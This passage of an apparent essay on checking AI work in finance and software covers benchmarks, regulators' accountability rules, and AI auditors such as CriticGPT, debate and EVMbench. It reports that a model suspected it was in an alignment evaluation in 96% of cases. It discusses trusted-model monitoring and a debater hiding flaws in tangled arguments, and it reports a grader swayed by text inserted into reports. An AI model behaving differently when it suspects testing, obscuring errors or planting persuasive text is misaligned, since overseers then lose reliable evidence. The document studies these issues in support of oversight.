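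The Lean code may also prove something different from what readers assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have thought so.

### Code, trades and contracts

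Programmers can use the same method, which Lean's developers promote for checking software and hardware as well as mathematics. The programmer writes a specification, which states exactly what the program must do, and an AI system writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. No one has to understand the program as long as the specification is correct.

Suppose the program has to sort a list of payments by date. If the specification requires only that the output be in date order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same payments as the input. It is then complete, and a proof that the program meets it covers every possible input list.

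Nobody can write a complete specification for a bank's lending system, which has to comply with changing laws, work with dozens of other programs and make sense to customers. Programmers can still prove that its most important parts work, such as the interest calculation, and test the rest.

A firm can verify some properties of a trading system too. It could prove that the software never places an order above £1 million, or never holds more than a fixed number of shares. It can't prove that the orders will make money, because that depends on what other people do later. The rule "buy only shares that will rise" is clear, but no program could check an order against it before placing it.

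It is hard to say what a correct result would be for a contract. A program can confirm that the instalments add up to the price and that every defined term has a definition, but not that a ten-year supply agreement deals sensibly with everything that might happen during its term, since nobody can list those events in advance. Contracts also use words such as "reasonable", which leave part of their meaning for a court to settle later. In the earlier steel contract example, a program could have reported that the price index had no replacement, but only if someone had already thought to require one.

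### Tests that mislead

Where nobody can write a complete specification, people must rely on tests, and several widely used tests of AI have turned out to be worse than they looked. SWE-bench Verified asks AI systems to fix real faults in open-source software, then runs automated tests on the repaired program. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, which could make their scores too high. Many of the tests OpenAI examined also rejected correct solutions, which made scores too low. These two faults do not cancel out predictably, so a buyer comparing two models by score could easily have picked the worse one.

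Code can also pass every test and still be poor work. For example, it may repeat the same calculation in six places, so a programmer who later corrects it may miss one. The coding company Cognition designed *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) to measure whether the people who maintain a project would accept an AI system's changes. The best score in Anthropic's comparison the following month was 49.1%, by Claude Fable 5.2. Some of the other changes may still have worked, since maintainers also reject working code that is hard to maintain. They consider readability part of a good result, so judging AI systems by results does not always remove the need for code that people can understand.

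A more serious problem is that a system may behave differently when it suspects a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution during it. Engineers had programmed the cars to do this, but AI models can come to suspect a test without anyone intending it. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

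The figure weakens any calculation based on the test results, though it does not show that the results were false, because a model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would at work. The rule of three assumes that tests are a fair sample of the system's work, and 3,000 good results are weak evidence of what a model does when it believes that its actions are real.

Defenders of testing reply that these are reasons to test better. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by examining its problems and tests, which people can read and repair. Developers can write new problems and keep them secret until the test. Firms can also test a system on real work. A lender could run a new model on every live application for three months without acting on its answers, then compare those answers with its own decisions. After that, it could keep checking a random sample of the model's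 decisions. Any ordinary case might then be part of the test, so the model could not easily behave well only when tested.

Testing works less well for agents, because some of their actions have effects that a trial run can't reproduce. For example, a large order from a trading agent would move the price, and a simulation provides only an estimate of how much. A firm can start the agent with small amounts of real money, but small orders may not show how large ones would affect the price.

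Defenders can also point out that explanations do not solve the problem, because a model that behaves well because it suspects a test could write a reassuring explanation for the same reason. A person or AI auditor who later checks what the model actually did is harder to fool, provided they can recognise a bad result.

London would allow AI systems only in uses where tests have shown that they work. A fraud model can meet that standard in weeks, and a sorting program can meet it with a proof. The results of a system that drafts ten-year supply agreements won't be known for years, so a firm that followed London's rule would still need a lawyer to read every draft.

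## The view that a named person must always answer

Even a well-tested system that people can explain will sometimes fail, and then somebody has to put things right. Most financial regulators allow a firm to use a system that nobody can fully explain, but only if the firm and an identifiable manager answer for what it does. A bank can't excuse a wrongly refused loan by blaming its algorithm or the company that supplied it.

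Supporters of this view argue that a regulator doesn't need to understand a neural network to ask who approved it, what evidence that person saw and who could have switched it off. These questions apply to any technology, so regulators can use rules they wrote before ChatGPT existed to question firms that use language models. Managers who know they will have to answer such questions also have a reason to demand explanations and tests where these are worth having.

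### Senior managers in Britain

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime is a response to the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking standards complained that top bankers had escaped personal responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. For senior managers, it works like this:

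1. The regulator approves people for the most senior jobs before they start.
2. A written statement sets out what each manager is responsible for.
3. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager personally. It has to show that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that job could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach or stop it.

Firms also have to certify that some less senior staff are fit for their jobs, including people who approve or monitor trading algorithms.

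There is no separate post of senior manager for AI, so responsibility for an AI system lies with the senior manager in charge of the business area that uses it. For banks, the Bank of England also issued principles in 2023 on managing model risk, the risk of loss from relying on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. They ask a bank to give one senior manager overall responsibility for managing that risk. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, describes the principles as neutral between technologies, though the Bank deliberately included points that matter for AI.

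In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many of them could not get into their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The following year they used the regime to fine its former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure that the supplier running the platform was ready. The manager's fine was less than 0.2% of the bank's, but a public finding can damage a career. Many firms could make the same mistake with AI, since most rely mainly on their suppliers' assurances about safety.

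### Trading algorithms in the EU

EU law goes into more detail about what the responsible people must do. It covers trading in which a computer decides such things as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement, whether or not the computer uses AI. Since 2018, firms have had to:

- test an algorithm before using it or changing it substantially, and have someone whom senior management has chosen authorise its use
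- limit what a new algorithm can do when it first goes live, for example by capping the number and value of its orders
- block orders automatically if the price is outside a set range or the order is too large
- monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem
- be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once
- review their systems every year, with senior management approving the report.

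A firm that buys its trading software remains fully responsible for meeting these requirements. Its compliance staff need only a general understanding of how the algorithms work, so the firm can comply without explaining individual orders.

A failure at the American broker Knight Capital shows why speed matters. On 1 August 2012 the firm began using new software but had not installed it on one of its eight servers, where old code started sending unwanted orders. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. An automatic limit on the firm's total position, or somebody ready to halt trading, would have reduced the loss.

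### What the US guidance leaves out

American banking agencies treat the problem as one of model risk. Their 2011 guidance asked banks to have objective, well-informed people challenge each model's assumptions and limitations. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the two other main federal bank regulators replaced it with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* explains that the new guidance is for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and covers AI unless it is generative or agentic.

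A bank that uses gradient boosting to score loan applicants can therefore follow the guidance, but a bank whose language model drafts contracts, or whose agent places trades, has to find guidance elsewhere. The agencies excluded these models as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to Davis Polk's *Visual memo key changes under federal banking agencies revised model risk*.

The exclusion does not release banks from responsibility. *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by Roval AI, which sells AI products, cites the next sentence of the same footnote. There, the agencies say they expect a bank's own risk management and governance to guide its controls for any tool outside the guidance. The agencies also promised to ask for information about how banks manage AI risks. That request was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

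Even for the models it covers, the guidance is fairly loose. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026), supervisors will criticise a bank only when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law, not just for departing from the guidance. This lets banks find better methods than the agencies could have written down. It also means that an American manager who approves a trading agent knows the bank will be responsible if the agent fails, but has no official standard for how much testing or supervision would have been enough. The EU's requirements at least set out what a manager must do before the agent starts trading.

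### From approving decisions to controlling the process

Human oversight is the tenth of the Financial Stability Board's twelve sound practices. The June draft asked firms to match it to the risk, complexity and autonomy of each system. For highly autonomous AI it described a "human in command", who decides how much autonomy the system has, sets its limits and manages its overall effects without approving each decision. It also suggested that firms:

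- have people other than the developers monitor a system once it is in use
- record who is responsible for the system at each stage of its life
- give every AI agent its own identifier, so that staff can tell which agent did what
- require one or two people to approve an agent's payments above a certain value
- let customers appeal against a decision, such as a refused loan.

Under the draft, a firm that lets AI do the monitoring stays accountable, and so do its staff.

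The Board strengthened its advice on agents in its final report of 15 October. It now calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers that make an agent stop and ask for approval, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). For example, a bank might let an agent pay invoices of up to £10,000 without approval. The agent could then split a £50,000 payment into five, even with no intent to deceive, so the bank should also limit what the agent pays each supplier in a day.

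The Board also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change is sensible for accountability too. A bank can discipline an employee who ignores instructions, and the employee may have to explain that decision in court. A bank that thinks of an agent as an employee may blame the agent in the same way, even though someone at the bank chose what the agent could do.

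All this is still voluntary. But in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), which discusses the June draft, Skadden expects the practices to influence how supervisors work because they bring together what the main financial regulators already ask for.

Some regulators doubt that having a person approve each decision gives much protection. Officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board have warned that checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI (Alexander, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, May 2026). They thought it more important that someone remain accountable for the integrity of the whole process, as someone would have been before the firm used AI.

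Suppose a bank uses AI to draft letters rejecting customers' complaints, and an employee approves each one. Under the officials' approach, a manager would also answer for which complaints go to the AI, what information it sees, how often customers successfully appeal, and whether the employee has time to read the letters. The manager could notice that appeals had doubled since a software update, which an employee reading one letter at a time would probably miss.

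Firms had already told the Bank of England much the same thing at three meetings in late 2025, described in its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). Several participants thought their usual way of validating models, which relies heavily on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, would become unsustainable as generative AI and agents spread. The rise of agents also challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Most saw no need yet for detailed AI rules. Firms have a financial interest in this view because they save money if they can drop human approval, but the regulators reached a similar conclusion.

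Regulators still want human checks. *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the European Banking Authority, which writes rules for EU banks, has been meeting national authorities to make sure that bankers adequately oversee work passing to AI, including routine back-office tasks. To satisfy both sets of regulators, a bank could make a manager responsible for the whole process, but it would also have to keep enough capable staff to check parts of it.

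### Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that relies heavily on computer models, had to answer for a failure that began in those models. In January 2025 it settled a case over the failure with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, without admitting or denying the agency's findings.

Firms like Two Sigma combine forecasts from many models. A new model is most useful if its forecasts differ from the existing ones, because the mistakes are then more likely to cancel out. Two Sigma's models had settings, called decorrelation parameters, meant to keep their forecasts from being too similar. One researcher changed these settings in more than a dozen models without permission, and the firm made investments it would not otherwise have made.

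A simple example shows why the settings matter. Suppose a firm places two bets, and the result of each has a standard deviation of $1 million, a measure of how far it typically falls from the average. If ρ is the correlation between the two results, the standard deviation of the total, in millions of dollars, is

√(1 + 1 + 2ρ)

If the bets are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the total has a standard deviation of about $1.41 million. If ρ is 0.9, it is about $1.95 million. In that case, a firm that believes the bets are unrelated would be taking 38% more risk than it thought, even though each bet looks the same on its own.

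The SEC found that by March 2019 Two Sigma employees had recognised weaknesses that left the firm's models open to harmful changes, but that the firm did not fix the weaknesses until August 2023. Changes to the models helped some funds and harmed others. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that were harmed, and paid $90 million in civil penalties. The penalties also covered a separate breach in which the firm required departing employees to state that they had not complained to a government agency.

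The SEC's settlement with two Two Sigma companies penalised no individual executive. In September 2025 federal prosecutors charged the researcher with fraud, alleging that the researcher made the changes to increase their own pay.

The clients got their money back without anyone having to explain why a model had bought a particular share. It was enough to know who could change the settings, who had changed them, and what the funds would have earned otherwise. This strongly supports the view that accountability can work for opaque systems.

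But accountability came only after the damage. Employees knew about the weaknesses for more than four years, and a basic restriction on who could edit the settings would probably have prevented the changes. The EU's trading rules require someone chosen by senior management to review important changes before they go live. Under the UK regime, a regulator could have asked which senior manager was responsible for the settings and what that manager had done since 2019. Nobody can know whether a named manager would have acted sooner, but it is easier to leave a problem alone when no particular person is responsible for it.

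### When nobody is at fault, or the wrong person is

At Two Sigma, investigators could trace the changes to a person. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias describes a harder case, in which machines keep learning after their makers hand them over. One example is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive stranded. Matthias argues that it is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it. Neither the lift's makers nor the building's managers could predict what it would learn. Matthias concludes that society must either do without such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible in the traditional sense.

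A trading model that retrains itself every night raises the same problem. Suppose it makes a disastrous trade. The developer, the risk manager and the trader on duty may all have done their jobs well. The developer built the model two years earlier, the risk manager approved a version that no longer exists, and the trader had no way to know that retraining on the previous day's prices had made the model worse.

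People still tend to look for someone to punish. The philosopher John Danaher argued in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) that this may lead them to find scapegoats. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control over what happened. The operator then shields the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

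One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve was shut because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many accounts blamed operator error, though the operators had acted on misleading information from equipment that other people had designed.

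An office worker who approves AI-prepared payments could end up in the same position. A worker who had to handle 400 payments in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. The bank could truthfully tell a regulator that a person approved every payment, and it could discipline the worker when a fraudulent payment got through, even though the bank had decided that 72 seconds was enough.

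### What it is fair to ask of a manager

The best reply to Matthias is that a manager can be responsible for allowing a mistake without being able to predict it exactly. A farmer who puts an aggressive bull in a field with a public footpath can foresee that it may charge someone, though not whom. Likewise, the manager who approves the self-training model can foresee that it will sometimes get worse overnight, even without foreseeing a particular bad trade. The manager can cap the model's losses, test each new version before it trades and keep the old one ready, and can be blamed for doing none of this.

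In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci separate several things that people want from responsibility, including finding someone who deserves blame, getting an account of what happened, and making sure that someone takes care beforehand. Financial rules can secure the last two even when an investigation finds that nobody deserves blame. Matthias's gap remains in those cases, but it does not mean that nobody is responsible, because the firm can still owe an explanation and compensation. Contract and product liability law largely determine who pays.

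The moral crumple zone, where people are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent, is a greater problem for this view because badly designed accountability creates it. The Financial Stability Board addresses this directly by requiring that overseers have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A reviewer with 72 seconds per payment lacks the ability, and the person who set that workload should answer for it. The UK regime helps by making people responsible who are senior enough to change the workload or switch the system off. But this works only if regulators investigate beyond the employee who clicked "approve", and if reviewers can still recognise a bad output when they have enough time. Experiments can test the second condition.

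Senior managers could also be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Suppose a manager is responsible for 200 AI systems, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A regulator that punished the manager for every serious failure would punish careful managers almost as often as careless ones, and few sensible people would take the job. This is a good reason for the UK's "reasonable steps" test, which protects managers from personal penalties if they did what could reasonably be expected of them.

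However, the test also gives managers a reason to collect paperwork. A manager can commission a report, hold a monthly meeting and file the minutes without learning much about any of the 200 systems. Fear of blame can also make firms too cautious. Participants at the Bank of England's roundtables reported that risk departments were slow to approve AI, partly because they wanted to be able to prove they had met supervisors' expectations. Participants disagreed about whether this caution was excessive. Clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable would help with both problems, because managers would guess less and regulators could check for specific safeguards instead of the volume of paperwork.

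### The Treasury Committee's criticism

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need before they can answer for harm caused by AI. It also called for stress tests specific to AI, and for the Treasury to bring the major AI and cloud providers under direct supervision by the same deadline. Insurance Times recounts that the committee's report on AI in financial services raised concerns that the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury were not doing enough about the risks, and accused them of a "wait and see" approach.

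The committee published replies from all three in April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Breeden, replying for the Bank, rejected the phrase "wait and see" and listed what the Bank had done, including its model risk principles, surveys and meetings with firms. The Bank has also made AI a supervisory priority for 2026. Breeden agreed that stress tests are valuable and described work on AI scenarios that would feed into the Bank's wider tests. She wrote that financial firms did not yet seem to be using generative or agentic AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risks were likely to grow, possibly fast.

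This is a fair answer to the charge of doing nothing, but a weaker one for a manager who wants to know what to do before approving an agent, because surveys and meetings help the Bank learn about AI and do not set a standard. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that the FCA also plans no rules specific to AI and expects firms to manage it under existing ones. But the FCA is preparing guidance on good and poor practice, and in May it asked for views on what good practice looks like. Examples could help a good deal. A description of how one bank tested an agent, what limits it set and when it switched the agent off would let other managers compare their own decisions with that bank's.

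Suppliers are harder to supervise through a firm's managers. A bank's senior manager can demand documents from an AI company and refuse to buy without them, but can't make it change a model that thousands of other customers use. Some firms at the roundtables also expected switching suppliers to become harder as they build agents into their core business. The UK has had rules since November 2024 for supervising "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The rules apply only to companies the Treasury designates. When Breeden wrote to the committee in April 2026, the Treasury was still gathering evidence and had not designated any.

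## The view that AI should check AI

A manager responsible for 200 AI systems can't read everything they produce, and hiring enough people to do it would use up most of the savings from using AI. Some people therefore want AI auditors to search every output for faults. People would then examine the reported faults and decide what to do about them.

Supporters argue that there is too much work for people to check. Nikhil Rathi, the chief executive of the FCA, said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026) that the regulator works with a billion rows of data a day. A person looking at one row a second for eight hours would get through 28,800, so looking at them all would take about 35,000 people. Agents make the problem worse because they can go wrong at any step. If a task takes 300 steps and each has a 0.1% chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or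 about 26%. A reviewer who reads only the final result may miss the error.

Supporters also argue that checking work is often easier than producing it, so an AI auditor, or a person with its help, could check work that neither could have done alone.

### When checking is easier

Suppose someone has to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,633. Trying the prime numbers in order, they would fail 23 times before reaching 89. Confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number using computation that would have taken one processor core about 2,700 years. A laptop can confirm their answer in a fraction of a second. A machine-checked proof is likewise much easier to check than to find.

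An AI auditor's warnings are usually easier to confirm than its approvals. If the auditor reports that clause 12 of a contract contradicts clause 30, a lawyer can read both clauses and see whether that is true. If it reports that a contract with 100 clauses contains no contradictions, the lawyer may have to compare all 4,950 pairs of clauses to be sure.

Checking work is sometimes as hard as doing it, as with forecasting a share price or finding a gap in a supply agreement. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) note that developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, because rating an answer is usually easier than writing an ideal one. They expected that even experts would soon be unable to judge some answers reliably, and built an AI critic to help.

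### A critic that lists faults

William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI had trained models to criticise answers in 2022. McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the idea to computer code with a model called CriticGPT, based on GPT-4. They trained it mostly like this:

1. ChatGPT wrote code in answer to a question.
2. A contractor added a subtle bug to the code and wrote a description of it.
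3. AI models wrote several critiques of the altered code, quoting the lines they objected to.
4. The contractor ranked the critiques, knowing what at least one of them ought to have found.
5. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and the critic learned to write critiques that this model scored highly.

If nobody knows what is wrong with a piece of code, a rater can easily prefer a confident critique that misses the worst fault. Planting bugs in the code solved this problem.

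CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human contractors, who had a median of five years' experience programming in Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". But McAleese and colleagues did not compare it with the best human reviewers. The contractors tended to write shorter reviews, and some didn't know the software libraries involved.

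The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, and longer critiques contained more real bugs and more false ones. Contractors who started from its list and could delete or add comments found about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false reports. This is good evidence for having AI list possible faults and a person confirm them. However, it comes from short pieces of code and a model that is now old, and McAleese and colleagues measured the results against known bugs.

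In ordinary work, AI review can take more time than it saves. Umut Cihan and colleagues studied an AI code reviewer at the appliance maker Beko in *Automated Code Review in Practice* (2025). Developers marked 74% of its comments as resolved, so many were probably useful. But the average time to finish reviewing a proposed change rose from just under six hours to more than eight, and developers complained about irrelevant or mistaken comments. The extra time may be worthwhile if the comments prevent serious faults, but the share of resolved comments does not show whether they do.

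A firm can also test its own auditor by planting errors. If it hides 50 known errors in contracts and the auditor finds 40, the auditor catches about 80% of errors like those. It may do worse on real errors of a kind that nobody thought to plant.

### Two systems that argue

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed another design in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and take turns attacking each other's arguments. A judge, who may know much less than either of them, picks the winner. Training rewards the systems for winning, in the hope that it is harder to defend a false claim than to expose one.

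Debate can save the judge a lot of reading. Suppose an investment proposal rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. The lowest level contains a million claims. If the proposal is wrong, the opposing system can point to the weak claim at each level, so the judge has to follow only six claims.

In an early test of debate, the judge was a simple program that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With randomly chosen pixels, it identified 59% of the digits. When two systems that could see the whole image argued by revealing pixels, it identified 89%. Akbir Khan and colleagues later tried debate with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges answered questions about stories they had not read. They got 60% right without help and 88% after reading a debate in which the systems could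 quote the story. McAleese and colleagues call this kind of test a "toy setting", because somebody who read the story could look up the answer.

The method works only if the honest side can find the weak claim. Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 how a dishonest debater could make an argument so long and tangled that the opponent knows it is wrong but can't find the mistake. A complicated justification for a trade could cause the same problem even without dishonesty.

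### Rival models and random samples

Banks already use a simpler check, which lenders developed for credit scoring. They call the model in use the champion and run a rival model, the challenger, on the same cases. They usually do this to see whether the challenger does better, but people can also use disagreements between the two to decide which cases to examine.

Suppose the champion and challenger models each wrongly approve or refuse 5% of 10,000 loan applications. If their errors are independent, the models disagree on about 950 applications, and 475 of those are the champion's mistakes. Staff who judged those 950 correctly would find 95% of the champion's 500 errors by reading less than a tenth of the applications. If both models made the same 500 errors, they would never disagree and the staff would find none of them. The Financial Stability Board therefore considers comparisons most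 helpful when the other model uses different data or methods. A challenger is less useful for contracts, since two good drafts may differ in almost every sentence.

People can also check the auditor by sampling its verdicts. The statistics come from Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who worked out in the 1920s how many items a factory inspector should test before accepting a batch. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research used a related method in *AI Control* (2023). A weaker but more trusted model scored a stronger model's code for suspiciousness, and people inspected a limited number of the most suspicious pieces.

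Sampling could change the calculation for the firm that signs 10,000 AI-drafted contracts a year, 100 of them with a serious error. A lawyer's review costs £200, and an undetected error costs the firm £10,000 and everyone together £50,000. Suppose an AI auditor that costs almost nothing flags 300 contracts, including 60 of the 100 bad ones, and lawyers read only those:

| | Lawyers read every contract | Lawyers read flagged contracts |
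|---|---|---|
| Cost of review | £2 million | £60,000 |
| Errors caught | 100 | 60 |
| Loss the firm avoids | £1 million | £600,000 |
| Loss everyone avoids, including the firm | £5 million | £3 million |

Reading every contract costs the firm £1 million more than it saves, but reading only the contracts flagged by an AI auditor leaves the firm £540,000 better off. The net benefit to everyone, including the firm, is almost the same, at £3 million for full review and £2.94 million for flagged contracts. An AI auditor that misses 40% of errors could therefore do nearly as much good as full human review, and the firm would have a reason to keep using it. This is a strong reply to the fear that competition will drive firms to stop checking.

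The firm still needs to know how many errors the auditor misses. For another £100,000, it could have lawyers read a random 500 of the 9,700 contracts that the auditor cleared. If they found two errors, the best estimate would be 39 missed errors, but anything from about 5 to 140 would be plausible, so the auditor might be catching over 90% of errors or only 30%. The estimate would improve over several years if neither the auditor nor the drafting system changed much. Another problem is that four out of five flags would be false alarms, and lawyers who kept seeing false alarms might start to dismiss correct flags.

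### Smart-contract audits

Smart contracts can hold large sums of money, and thefts from them are often irreversible, so developers commonly pay for an audit before launch. In February 2026 OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released EVMbench, a test of AI agents based on 120 serious flaws that people had found in 40 earlier audits. The best agent detected 45.6% of them. Paradigm expects agents to do a growing share of audits.

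In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) repeated the detection test the following month with 26 combinations of models and supporting software. The best combination, which used Claude Opus 4.6, found 57 of the 120 flaws, or 47.5%. However, most of the audits were old enough for the models to have seen them in training. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, had raised the same objection.

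Peng and colleagues therefore also tested agents on 22 real thefts that happened after the models came out. Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases the researchers could grade, or 65%. Memorisation can't explain that result, but the sample is small, and the agent's true detection rate could plausibly be between about 41% and 85%. All or nearly all of the eight agents found the flaw in six of the thefts. None found it in four others, so running more of these agents together would not have caught those flaws. One agent came second among the 26 on the old audits but last among the eight on the new thefts, so a firm that chooses its auditor by benchmark score may choose a poor one.

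Another AI model, GPT-5, judged whether the agents' reports described the known flaws. It accepted three of the 120 incorrect reports that Peng and colleagues gave it, and four when they added text asserting that the reports were correct. Two newer models accepted only one in each test. These error rates are low, but they show that a claim inside the work being checked can sway an auditor.

None of these scores counts false alarms. An agent that flagged every line of code could score very well and still be useless to a developer. Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) reports that the company's specialised tool found 67% of the flaws, compared with 47% for Claude Opus, but Nethermind was testing its own product.

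Peng and colleagues recommend that agents make a first pass and human auditors then look for unusual flaws and remove false alarms. BlockSec, the security firm where Zhou works, would benefit from continued demand for human auditors, but the results support the advice. Those results come from models released by February 2026, and newer models may do considerably better.

### The PHP emergency

AI auditing has helped to uncover critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found a critical flaw in August 2026 with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Google's security team Wiz said it found the flaws independently some weeks later, using Google's Gemini 4 Argon and the same OpenAI model. PHP released emergency fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October.

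Two teams reached the same result, so the discovery probably wasn't just luck. But both used GPT-5.6 Sol, so their agreement is weaker evidence on whether different models would find the same flaws. Calif used only generally available models and no special tools, and thought that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. It also warned that no model could yet find "all bugs" from simple prompts. People wrote most of PHP before AI coding tools existed, so the case is better evidence that AI can find people's mistakes than that it can find its own.

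After the flaws were found, people still had to confirm and fix them. A small group of volunteers and paid contractors handles security reports for PHP. According to Daubois's *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026), one of them reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before it gets a verdict. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that a shortage of specialists and the need for consensus had slowed work on one flaw for months. The project then had to bring the release forward because identifiers for the flaws leaked. If AI auditors report faults faster than specialists can confirm and repair them, fixing faults becomes the bottleneck.

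The repairs needed checking too. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that on 19 November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete fix for the October emergency.

It is hard to say how much harm the audits prevented. British and EU cyber agencies had advised organisations to take systems offline before the October fixes were ready. SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) that attackers had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but it had found no mass attacks by 26 October. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the response was an overreaction. The lack of mass attacks could mean the danger was smaller than people feared, or that the warnings and fixes worked.

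### Banks and their supervisors

The Financial Stability Board's June draft uses the term "AI-in-the-loop" for AI that helps people supervise AI. The AI monitors a system's performance and sends an alert when something looks wrong, and a person decides how to respond. The Board also suggests that people regularly spot-check generative AI's output, which could reveal faults that set off no alert.

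People can sometimes check the rules that produce decisions instead of reading each output. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a large bank that monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. An AI agent proposes detection rules, and the bank's analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's rules for card fraud. The bank credits it with helping cut fraud losses by more than 20% in half a year, though other changes may have contributed. One rule can apply to millions of payments, so analysts can cover far more payments by reviewing rules than by checking payments one by one.

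Supervisors want similar help. A planned reform would add about 60,000 businesses to the FCA's anti-money-laundering work, on top of the roughly 35,500 firms whose conduct it regulates. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) argues that the FCA will need software to read filings and rank risks because its staff can't do it all. The FCA expects to take on the businesses gradually between late 2028 and 2030, so it has some time to prepare.

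Rathi said in June that the FCA was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, alongside its own judgment. In October a draft of another speech suggested that agents could review cases, bring together information and point out gaps, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026). The draft gave no timetable.

Other regulators are also adopting AI. According to The Asian Banker, the International Organization of Securities Commissions, the global body for market regulators, reported in May that some members were experimenting with "AI as a judge", in which one AI system assesses another. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* describes work at the US derivatives regulator. On 4 December, Davis (2026) reported in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that agencies were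 using AI to monitor communications and firms' exposures, the positions on which the firms could lose money.

Rathi's October draft would leave judgments about possible AI-driven market manipulation to human specialists. If an agent chose which cases the specialists saw, they could correct its false alarms but might never learn about manipulation it had missed, so they would also need to examine a random sample of the trading the agent had judged normal.

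## Whether people can still find the errors

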